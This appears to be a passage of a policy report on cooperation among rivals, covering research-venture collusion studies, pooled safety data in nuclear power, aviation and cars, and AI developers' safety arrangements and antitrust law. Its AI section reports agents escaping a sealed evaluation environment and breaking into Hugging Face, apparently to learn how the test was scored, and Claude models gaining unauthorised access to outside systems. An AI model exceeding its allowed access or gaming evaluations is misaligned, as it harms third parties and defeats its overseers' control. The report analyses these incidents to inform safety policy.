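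*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, by Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland, examines American ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 for signs of collusion. In August 1993, the Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first firm that reported a cartel before an investigation had started. This made cartels riskier, because any member could turn the others in, but it didn't change the scientific benefits of joint research. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have affected their decisions to join.

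Goeree and Helland estimated that after the change, the average probability of joining a given venture fell by 34% for telecommunications firms, 33% for computer and semiconductor makers, and 27% for oil refiners. These falls are relative, so a fall of a third would reduce a 3% chance of joining to 2%.

The estimates don't mean that a third of ventures were cartels. Some firms may have joined mainly for the research and valued easier collusion as a small extra, and others may have left because they feared that innocent meetings would look suspicious. The comparison is also across time, so other changes in these industries could have made ventures less attractive. Two months before the immunity policy, however, Congress extended the protections of the 1984 Act to joint production, which should have encouraged firms to form more ventures.

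Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, looked instead at how members' market shares changed. To illustrate their test, we can imagine three battery makers that each have a unit cost of $10 and face the same demand as in the earlier two-firm example. Two of the firms form a venture that cuts their unit cost to $8.

| What the two members do | Price | Members' combined market share |
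|---|---|---|
| No venture | $12.50 | 67% |
| Cut costs and compete | $11.50 | 82% |
| Cut costs and collude | $12.67 | 64% |
| Collude without cutting costs | $13.33 | 50% |

The outsider's costs haven't changed, so it sells more only if the price has risen. A fall in the members' market share therefore shows both collusion and harm to customers, even if the members' costs have also fallen. The test can miss milder collusion, because if the venture cut costs enough, the members could collude a little and still gain share.

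Duso and colleagues applied this test to ventures registered under the 1984 Act, allowing for the fact that firms with rising or falling shares may have been more likely to join. They found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to large networks, linked by several ventures at once. Ventures among firms that did not compete seemed to make their members more efficient. This fits Katz's conclusion that joint research is most likely to benefit society when members compete weakly.

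Members' market share can also fall without collusion. If the venture's findings reach outsiders, as SEMATECH's did, the outsiders' costs fall too, and they may gain sales. The test can't detect collusion in a venture that covers the whole industry, since its members always have 100% of the market. Both this study and Goeree and Helland's rely on ventures whose members chose to notify the government. Firms planning to fix prices might avoid that attention, or they might register to make their meetings look respectable.

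A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher sees every price. *Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?* (Suetens, 2008) found that pairs of players who could make binding agreements on research also set more collusive prices. Each market had only two players, which made collusion easier than it would be in most industries.

None of these studies suggests that a typical research venture is a cartel, but together they make it hard to assume that rivals will cooperate on research without affecting prices. The finding on networks also points to a gap in how authorities review ventures. Firms notify the American government of one venture at a time, and each may look harmless. To see the pattern Duso and colleagues found, an authority would have to check which competitors keep meeting in different ventures.

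## Pooling safety data through a neutral body: nuclear power, aviation and cars

Rival firms in the American nuclear power, airline and car industries give confidential data on their failures to a neutral body in their industry, which returns only combined or anonymised findings. The nuclear body is a partial exception, because its incident reports can identify the plant.

Serious accidents are rare, so a firm learns slowly from its own. Suppose a false alarm occurs once in every 100,000 flights. An airline that makes 50,000 flights a year has only a 9% chance of seeing it more than once in a year, and might dismiss a single case as a fluke. Forty such airlines would together see it about 20 times a year. *Safety Data Sharing*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, says that many operators generate too little data to understand their own risks.

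| | INPO (nuclear utilities) | ASIAS (airlines) | PARTS (carmakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw data | INPO's inspection teams | MITRE, after airlines remove the names of crews and companies | MITRE |
| What members get back | Plant evaluations and warnings about incidents elsewhere | Studies of hazards and an industry average to compare themselves with | Combined results and a private benchmark |
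| What the rules forbid | Publication without INPO's consent, and use by the regulator as a basis for action | Use of confidential data by government inspectors overseeing airlines | Punishment, and use for competitive advantage |
| Who pays | Members | Federal Aviation Administration | U.S. Department of Transportation |

### Inspections by peers

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should set and police higher standards. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO had no legal authority over utilities. It evaluated each plant about every 17 months against objectives stricter than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) minimum,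 and left the utility to decide how to meet them. INPO's members have thus agreed to exceed a legal minimum, unlike BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, which broke the law by agreeing not to.

The inspection teams include staff from other utilities, and INPO gives each plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives must attend a meeting where INPO discusses the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

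INPO also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored company that insures nuclear plants and covers part of the cost of replacement electricity during a shutdown. The insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad evaluation can cost a utility money even though the public never sees it.

Between inspections, INPO screens incidents and warns other utilities about those that could happen at their plants. In June 1989, a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a jumper cable in the wrong place while trying to clear an electrical fault. Two reactor pumps lost power, and the utility had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent its members a report on the incident in September and planned a broader study of power losses at three plants.

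American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979, but nobody has isolated INPO's contribution. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit". *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, lists INPO as one cause alongside a strong regulator and the utilities' own safety culture.

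### Flight data from rival airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that by January 2013 ASIAS had access to more than 136,000 voluntary safety reports and to recordings from over 9 million flights. A recording can show that an aircraft approached a runway too fast, and the crew's report may explain why. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions approves every analysis.

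One early study examined false or overcautious ground-proximity alarms in Northern California, and analysts later used it to find other places with frequent alarms. According to ASIAS's own history, this work led the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, to adopt three safety measures. In 2014, the team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident prompting them. In 2022, an ASIAS analysis led Denver's airport to adopt an angled approach to one runway, which keeps arriving aircraft farther from those landing on the runway beside it.

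These changes are good evidence that the pool affects how airlines fly, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented. MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021) cites an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a domestic commercial flight between 1998 and 2008, followed by a former FAA administrator's statement that ASIAS "directly contributed" to the country's safety record. But the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had already reported an 83% fall in fatal accidents in autumn 2007, just as ASIAS was starting. Any contribution from ASIAS came later, when fatal accidents were already rare, which makes its effect harder to measure.

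The data also have gaps. In 2013, flight recordings covered only about 41% of the operations of the larger scheduled airlines. One airline collected 60–75% of its recordings each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download them all.

### Measuring automatic brakes

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), set up in 2018, adapts the ASIAS model to cars. Its members now include eleven carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Carmakers tell MITRE which driver-assistance features each car had when it left the factory, and MITRE uses identification numbers to match the cars with police crash reports. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers supplied data on 98 million cars, and MITRE found 7.7 million of them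 in crash reports from 16 states.

Police reports don't show how much each car was driven, so PARTS uses cars hit from behind as a baseline for comparing cars with and without automatic braking. A car's own automatic brakes should have little effect on how often it is hit from behind. In the data behind PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with automatic braking made up about 38% of the cars hit from behind but only 21% of those that hit the car in front. If the brakes did nothing, the two shares should be similar. The gap implies that automatic braking prevents about 57% of crashes into the car in front, but cars that have it are also newer and have somewhat different drivers. PARTS adjusts for such differences and arrives at lower figures, which its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) breaks down by injury.

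| Crashes into the car in front | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval | Crashes with automatic braking | Crashes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 115,223 | 467,498 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 8,375 | 37,663 |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 1,064 | 4,680 |

Other features were much less effective. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant crashes by 8.5%. Systems that steer a car back into its lane cut single-car road departures by about 5%, and lane warnings alone had no clear effect. All these figures compare cars by their factory-installed equipment, which some drivers may have switched off.

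The last row of the table helps explain why carmakers pool these data. If the 1,064 fatal or serious crashes were spread evenly across nine companies, each would have fewer than 120 to study. A large company can still learn a lot alone. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that General Motors and the University of Michigan studied more than 700,000 crashes involving GM cars and found that various features reduced injury crashes by 14–57%. The pool probably helps smaller companies such as Mazda or Mitsubishi more, and it gives every member an industry average to compare itself with.

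PARTS has shown that automatic brakes work, but not that its research improved them. The brakes prevented 46% of these crashes in 2015–2017 models and 52% in 2021–2023 models, but carmakers had already designed most of the later models by November 2022, when PARTS published its first study of the brakes' effectiveness. The pool's influence is more likely to appear in future cars. Its 2026 report identifies conditions in which cars with automatic braking still crash more often than expected, including on curves, on winter roads and with older drivers. On icy roads, they made up 31% of the cars that hit the one in front, compared with 21% on dry roads. PARTS warns that the difference may partly reflect regional variation in how many cars have the feature.

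### Why rivals report their failures

Suppose ten utilities each run one plant, and one utility discovers a fault in a valve that all ten use. Warning the others would reduce the chance of an accident at each of their nine plants by 1 in 1,000. If an accident at any of those plants would cost the first utility $200 million in shutdowns and new rules, the warning saves it $1.8 million on average. If an accident at a rival would instead bring it $50 million in new business, the warning costs it $450,000 on average.

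Nuclear power is close to the first case. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as self-regulation through peer review, and the NRC notes that the industry recognizes that any one utility's actions affect all the others. Carmakers are closer to the second case, since a defect in one brand may send buyers to another. This may be why utilities pay for INPO themselves, while taxpayers fund PARTS and, as NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) notes, ASIAS.

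Firms also share more readily when they don't compete on what they are sharing. Most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, and airlines compete mainly on fares and schedules. Carmakers do advertise safety, but PARTS asks less of them. For its main studies, they supplied lists of vehicle equipment, and the crash records came from the police. MITRE's *Merging Auto Technologies with Crash Data Saves Lives on U.S. Roads* (2025) says that nobody may use the data for competitive advantage, which would rule out advertising a good result. PARTS also includes a type of vehicle only if at least three carmakers supply models of it, so its published results can't rank brands. Each carmaker sees only its own benchmark, and the government sees none of them, according to MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025).

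An intermediary that relies on voluntary reports can't easily tell when a firm is hiding a failure, but a regulator makes failures harder to hide. Utilities have to report shutdowns and other significant events to the NRC, whatever they tell INPO. PARTS gets most of its crash reports from NHTSA. ASIAS depends more on goodwill, because airlines choose whether to join and which recordings to supply. However, flight recorders capture mistakes that crews don't mention.

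People who report their own mistakes also need protection, because otherwise the most careful reporters would look the most dangerous. One of the programmes that supply data to ASIAS lets aviation employees report safety violations without fear of legal or disciplinary action. Kolly and Czapp, in *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS)*, list a similar principle, that nobody may use the pool's data or results to punish a member.

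### Secrecy and leniency

The confidentiality that persuades firms to share can keep the public from learning about hazards. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year at the time. In one case, three plants had set a type of relief valve incorrectly, which could have made it harder to shut a reactor down safely. The public could still read each plant's own incident reports, but not INPO's warning that other plants might have the same problem.

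INPO argued that publicity would make staff less candid and lead utilities to concentrate on meeting the legal minimum. That is a reasonable defence of confidential plant evaluations but a weak reason to withhold a warning about a valve, since such a warning need not reveal how well anyone runs a plant. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

A private inspector may also be too lenient, or give the regulator an excuse to do less. In 1982, the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive. But one of the NRC's management inspections, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, missed the potential for equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system, and INPO's evaluations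 may have had the same weakness. By 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors also had to read INPO's evaluations and check that utilities had reported any significant safety problems the evaluations described.

FAA inspectors had less access. In the inspector general's survey, 74% of inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS said seeing national trends from its confidential data would improve their oversight of airlines. An FAA official quoted by The Washington Times (2013) replied that airlines would not share information unless it was kept secret, and that ASIAS had helped produce 16 major safety initiatives. But national trends would not have exposed any one airline. The FAA had planned to give some of its staff this information in 2010 but postponed the change to 2015.

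NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains that PARTS makes decisions by consensus. A single carmaker can therefore block a study that might embarrass it. PARTS also doesn't tell car buyers whose brakes work best. But carmakers take part voluntarily and could leave if PARTS published rankings, and NHTSA separately tests new cars and publishes the results.

Sharing data is also of little use if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that safety data had shown repeated close encounters near the airport, and that the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, the NTSB's report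 added that limited access to such data had made it harder for industry and government to identify the danger. These findings concern aviation safety data in general, not ASIAS alone. But in a follow-up review of ASIAS, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA still had no robust process for prioritising analyses. INPO returns to each plant and discusses the results in front of other chief executives, whereas ASIAS passes its findings to a separate team that decides whether anyone should act.

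## What AI developers pool for safety

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have had much less time than utilities or airlines to pool their safety work. Since 2023, some of them have set up a small research fund and a confidential channel for warnings, and two have tested each other's models. Three are planning a body to set common standards. Each company still funds and runs most of its own safety research.

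### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member needs the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and a documented record of safety work.

The members pool money in the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers. The four founders and several philanthropies started it in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum announced the first grants in April 2024 and another group in December 2025. Such a fund suits research that would help every developer but that none would gain much from funding alone. It is small compared with SEMATECH, whose members together paid roughly ten times as much every year, in late-1980s dollars.

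In March 2025, the members also agreed to share some of what they find. The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as groups trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to attack computer systems or to act autonomously.

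Sharing is voluntary, and members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives as examples testing models, strengthening safeguards and training a model to close a known safety gap. PARTS has a similar rule against using its data for competitive advantage, but the Forum's rule is harder to police. If a carmaker advertised its PARTS benchmark, its rivals would notice. If a developer learns that a rival's model has become much better at hacking, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer uses that information to build safeguards or to train a more capable model.

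The Forum returns combined findings, as MITRE does, but it also brings together the teams at each company that work on a given risk, so the people who receive a warning can understand it and act on it. But a company that reports an embarrassing flaw may expose itself to its competitors.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no count of the warnings shared and no example of a change that one of them had caused, so outsiders cannot verify the benefits. The Forum has good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but it could publish figures without helping attackers.

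Members have also used the shared information to work together on guidance for how models should respond to biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and on datasets for testing models on such questions. If six companies each needed a test that cost $1 million to build, sharing one would save them $5 million. But any problem the shared test misses could go unnoticed at all six.

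Members also use the Forum to cooperate against outsiders. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies have used it to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so that they can detect Chinese competitors that do this in breach of their terms of service. All three could lose business to a cheap copy, and each may fail to notice a competitor that divides its questions among them. Because the exchange protects the members' commercial lead, it is weak evidence that they would share a finding that gave one of them an edge over the others.

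### Testing each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. They published the results on August 27.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Flattering users, helping with misuse, protecting itself from shutdown, undermining oversight | Resisting jailbreaks, putting developers' instructions before users', inventing facts, scheming |
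| Main findings | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests | Claude handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and it declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts |

A rival with different methods may find problems that a developer's own tests miss. Swapping tests also limits free-riding, because each company gets the other's work only by doing some itself. But each company chose and ran its own tests separately, and OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

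The companies gave each other access to their models through their developer interfaces, with some safeguards relaxed. They did not share training data or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They tested only models already available to customers, although a warning is most valuable before release. By the time they published their results, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

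### How the lessons of July 2026 spread

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Other developers learned from the accident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to related activity, but they let the evaluation continue |
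| July 11–13 | The break-in at Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to review its own evaluations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes three incidents of its own |
| Early August | Meta discloses a similar incident |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report, and two outside organisations publish theirs |

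OpenAI (2026) released its first account a day after linking its agents to the attack. Anthropic started its review two days later, and by July 24 it had found incidents dating back to April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have looked for the incidents until much later.

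The causes were different. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, while Anthropic and a contractor had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic therefore learned from OpenAI what to check, namely whether its own sealed environments were really sealed. OpenAI could share that lesson in one public announcement, but Anthropic still had to do its own search.

Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. Within about a week, Meta had become the third major developer to disclose such a breach (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), though it is unclear whether the earlier disclosures prompted Meta's. About a month after its first report, Anthropic also described new practices for outside evaluators in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

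OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test, an incomplete explanation that took five weeks to correct. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that OpenAI had asked to investigate, concluded that the models already knew how to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A developer that acted only on the first explanation might have hidden its answers better without addressing the models' main motive.

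Most of the delay came before July 21. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team saw warning signs in late May, about eight weeks before the public disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert in June. The Forum recommends voluntarily sharing early warnings of this kind when an event is not serious enough for a formal report, and its agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously. Yet Anthropic attributes its review to OpenAI's public announcement and doesn't mention a warning through the Forum.

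OpenAI may not have known it had a warning to share. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the earlier observations were. On July 17, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A company can't share a warning through a pool if the warning hasn't reached the right people inside the company.

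Hugging Face, which is not a member of the Forum, had already made the attack public when OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. That left OpenAI less room to stay silent than a company whose accident had harmed no outsider. State laws might not have forced OpenAI to disclose the incident, whereas American nuclear utilities cannot choose to stay silent about theirs. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is doubtful that the break-in met that test.

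The investigation may have given AI developers something closer to MITRE. OpenAI supplied METR and Redwood with about 1,300 records of what its agents did and how they reasoned, and Anthropic plans to have METR review Anthropic's incidents too. METR would then have detailed evidence from two rivals and could look for common causes. But OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of July 7–13, which excluded the early signs in May and June.

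### Standards and audits

Also in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would test the most powerful models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because testing on this scale would need expensive computers and highly skilled staff. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

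Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch.

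The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some of the planners doubted that it had enough resources. Members will share rules and a modest administrative bill if the Authority only writes standards, plus the cost of trials and perhaps the results if it also runs a testing laboratory.

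The model for the Authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. But the law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The companies' current plan includes no such supervision, and they have not said how they would punish a developer that broke the rules. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public concern.

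On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has since set a deadline of December 31 for developers to hire outside safety auditors. They also have to form internal safety teams by that date, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

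Under these deadlines, each company opens itself to an auditor but not to its rivals. Lessons could spread if several companies hired the same auditor or if auditors published their findings, but hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee either. The companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and possibly before the Authority that is supposed to certify auditors exists.

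### How much of this is joint experimentation

| Arrangement | Costs | Results | Spending decisions | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Shared | Come from outside researchers | Cover only the fund's grants | Run by outside researchers |
| Forum agreement, including work on copying | Each company pays for its own research | Members share selected warnings and test data | Separate | Separate |
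| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Each paid for the tests it ran | Published | Separate | Swapped |
| Disclosures after July 2026 | Each company paid for its own review | Published | Separate | Separate |
| Standards Authority, if launched | Probably shared | Undecided | Common rules for testing | Undecided |
| Audits under the Accord | Separate | No duty to tell rivals | Separate | Separate |

Little of what AI developers pool for safety is joint experimentation. Developers jointly pay for research through the AI Safety Fund, and OpenAI and Anthropic once tested each other's models, but neither arrangement involves rivals planning and running an experiment together. The rest is shared findings, common standards and separate audits.

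No existing arrangement commits its members to a level of safety research, the kind of commitment that corrects free-riding in the bandit models. After the July incident, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, but it acted alone. A promise by several developers to slow down or spend more together would be much deeper cooperation, and its legality is disputed.

The current exchanges probably don't discourage much research, because companies need to find jailbreaks anyway to protect their own products. Sharing would be more likely to discourage research if companies began to share the results of expensive safety research while each still set its own budget. That arrangement does worst in Kamien and colleagues' model.

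### Who is outside

| Developers | Forum agreement | Planning the Standards Authority | December audit deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | Not among the six |
| Nvidia, SpaceX | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere and other smaller firms | No | No | Not among the six |
| Chinese developers | No | No | Not among the six |

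SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI, competes directly with the Forum's members but doesn't belong to the Forum. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that xAI agreed to give federal testers early versions of its models. This lets the government check the models for dangers, but SpaceX still doesn't get the warnings that the Forum's members send one another.

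Smaller developers may need such warnings more, since they have fewer people to look for flaws, but they can't easily meet the Forum's requirement for resources. Some also fear that larger rivals will write rules to suit themselves. In September, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Smaller firms have a similar complaint about the federal government, which discussed its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. The Standards Authority isn't expected to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, but it could if their models become capable enough, so its members would decide when a competitor has to meet their standards.

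The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing more widely would spread warnings further but would also make a jailbreak more likely to leak to someone who wants to use it. Including Chinese developers would be harder still, because some members already use the Forum to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. For now, outsiders depend mostly on what members publish, as they did after the July incident. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so their developers will need to know how to test them safely.

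## The dispute over antitrust protection for AI safety cooperation

AI developers often cite antitrust law as a reason for not cooperating more on safety, but how good a reason it is depends on the kind of cooperation. Warning rivals about a model's failure probably carries little legal risk, as does testing models together under a careful contract. But an agreement to delay a release or a training run could be illegal even if its purpose is good. A bill that four members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would protect all three kinds of cooperation, and most of the dispute is about delay.

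### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt cooperation from antitrust law if its exclusive purpose is to reduce one of six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies, builds or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
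- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security, public health or safety.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, creating a substantial risk of any of the above or benefiting one of the four countries.

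Cooperation can count as "exclusive" even if an insubstantial part of it serves other purposes. The list leaves out many familiar safety problems, so two companies that shared information about chatbots that give bad medical advice would probably get no protection.

Companies could exchange information about a covered risk or assistance with it, including software, hardware, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if they first sent the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The department would not have to approve the agreement, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn of the agreement.

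A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. Claimants could therefore still sue, and the company would usually have to hand over documents and argue about its motives before it could win. Companies that received information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

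The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop cooperation undertaken in good faith if the Attorney General showed that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a good-faith agreement among careful developers to stop training might increase those risks by letting a careless developer take the lead.

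Companies could not use the exchange provision to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or swap price and cost information. The bill doesn't repeat this limit for delays, presumably because any joint delay restricts what customers can buy. If companies used a delay to raise prices, it would still fail the exclusive-purpose test.

| | Probable treatment now | Help from the joint-research statute | Change under the bill |
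|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a model failure to rivals | Rule of reason, low risk | Some, mainly for a standing written agreement | Exempt if the failure involves a covered risk |
| Jointly testing unreleased models | Rule of reason, more risk if testers learn commercial plans | Substantial | Exempt if the tests concern covered risks |
| Agreeing to delay a release or training run | Possibly per se illegal | None | Exempt after notice to the Justice Department |

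### Reporting a failure

Suppose a developer discovers that its test agents can escape from a widely used type of sealed test environment and warns two rivals. The warning contains no information about prices, customers or launch dates, and it helps the rivals make safer products. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a similar view of warnings about cyberattacks in 2014, and Congress exempted such warnings from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

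Supporters of new protection disagree about whether the 2015 act already covers some AI failures. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that it does. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane consider the act too focused on traditional cybersecurity. The answer probably depends on the type of failure, because a method for stealing a model looks like an ordinary cyber threat, while a model's tendency to deceive its testers does not.

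The joint-research statute helps somewhat, because it can guarantee that courts judge such an exchange under the rule of reason, but it limits damages only after the parties notify the government. Schnabel and Crane argue that notification will generally be unavailable, because a formal contract often doesn't suit such fast-moving work. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to call someone at a company outside the Frontier Model Forum. It is less of a problem for the Forum's members, who have had a standing agreement since March 2025 and could presumably notify the government of it.

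The bill would make the warning about the test environment exempt without any notice, since escaping agents reduce people's ability to control AI.

### Testing unreleased models together

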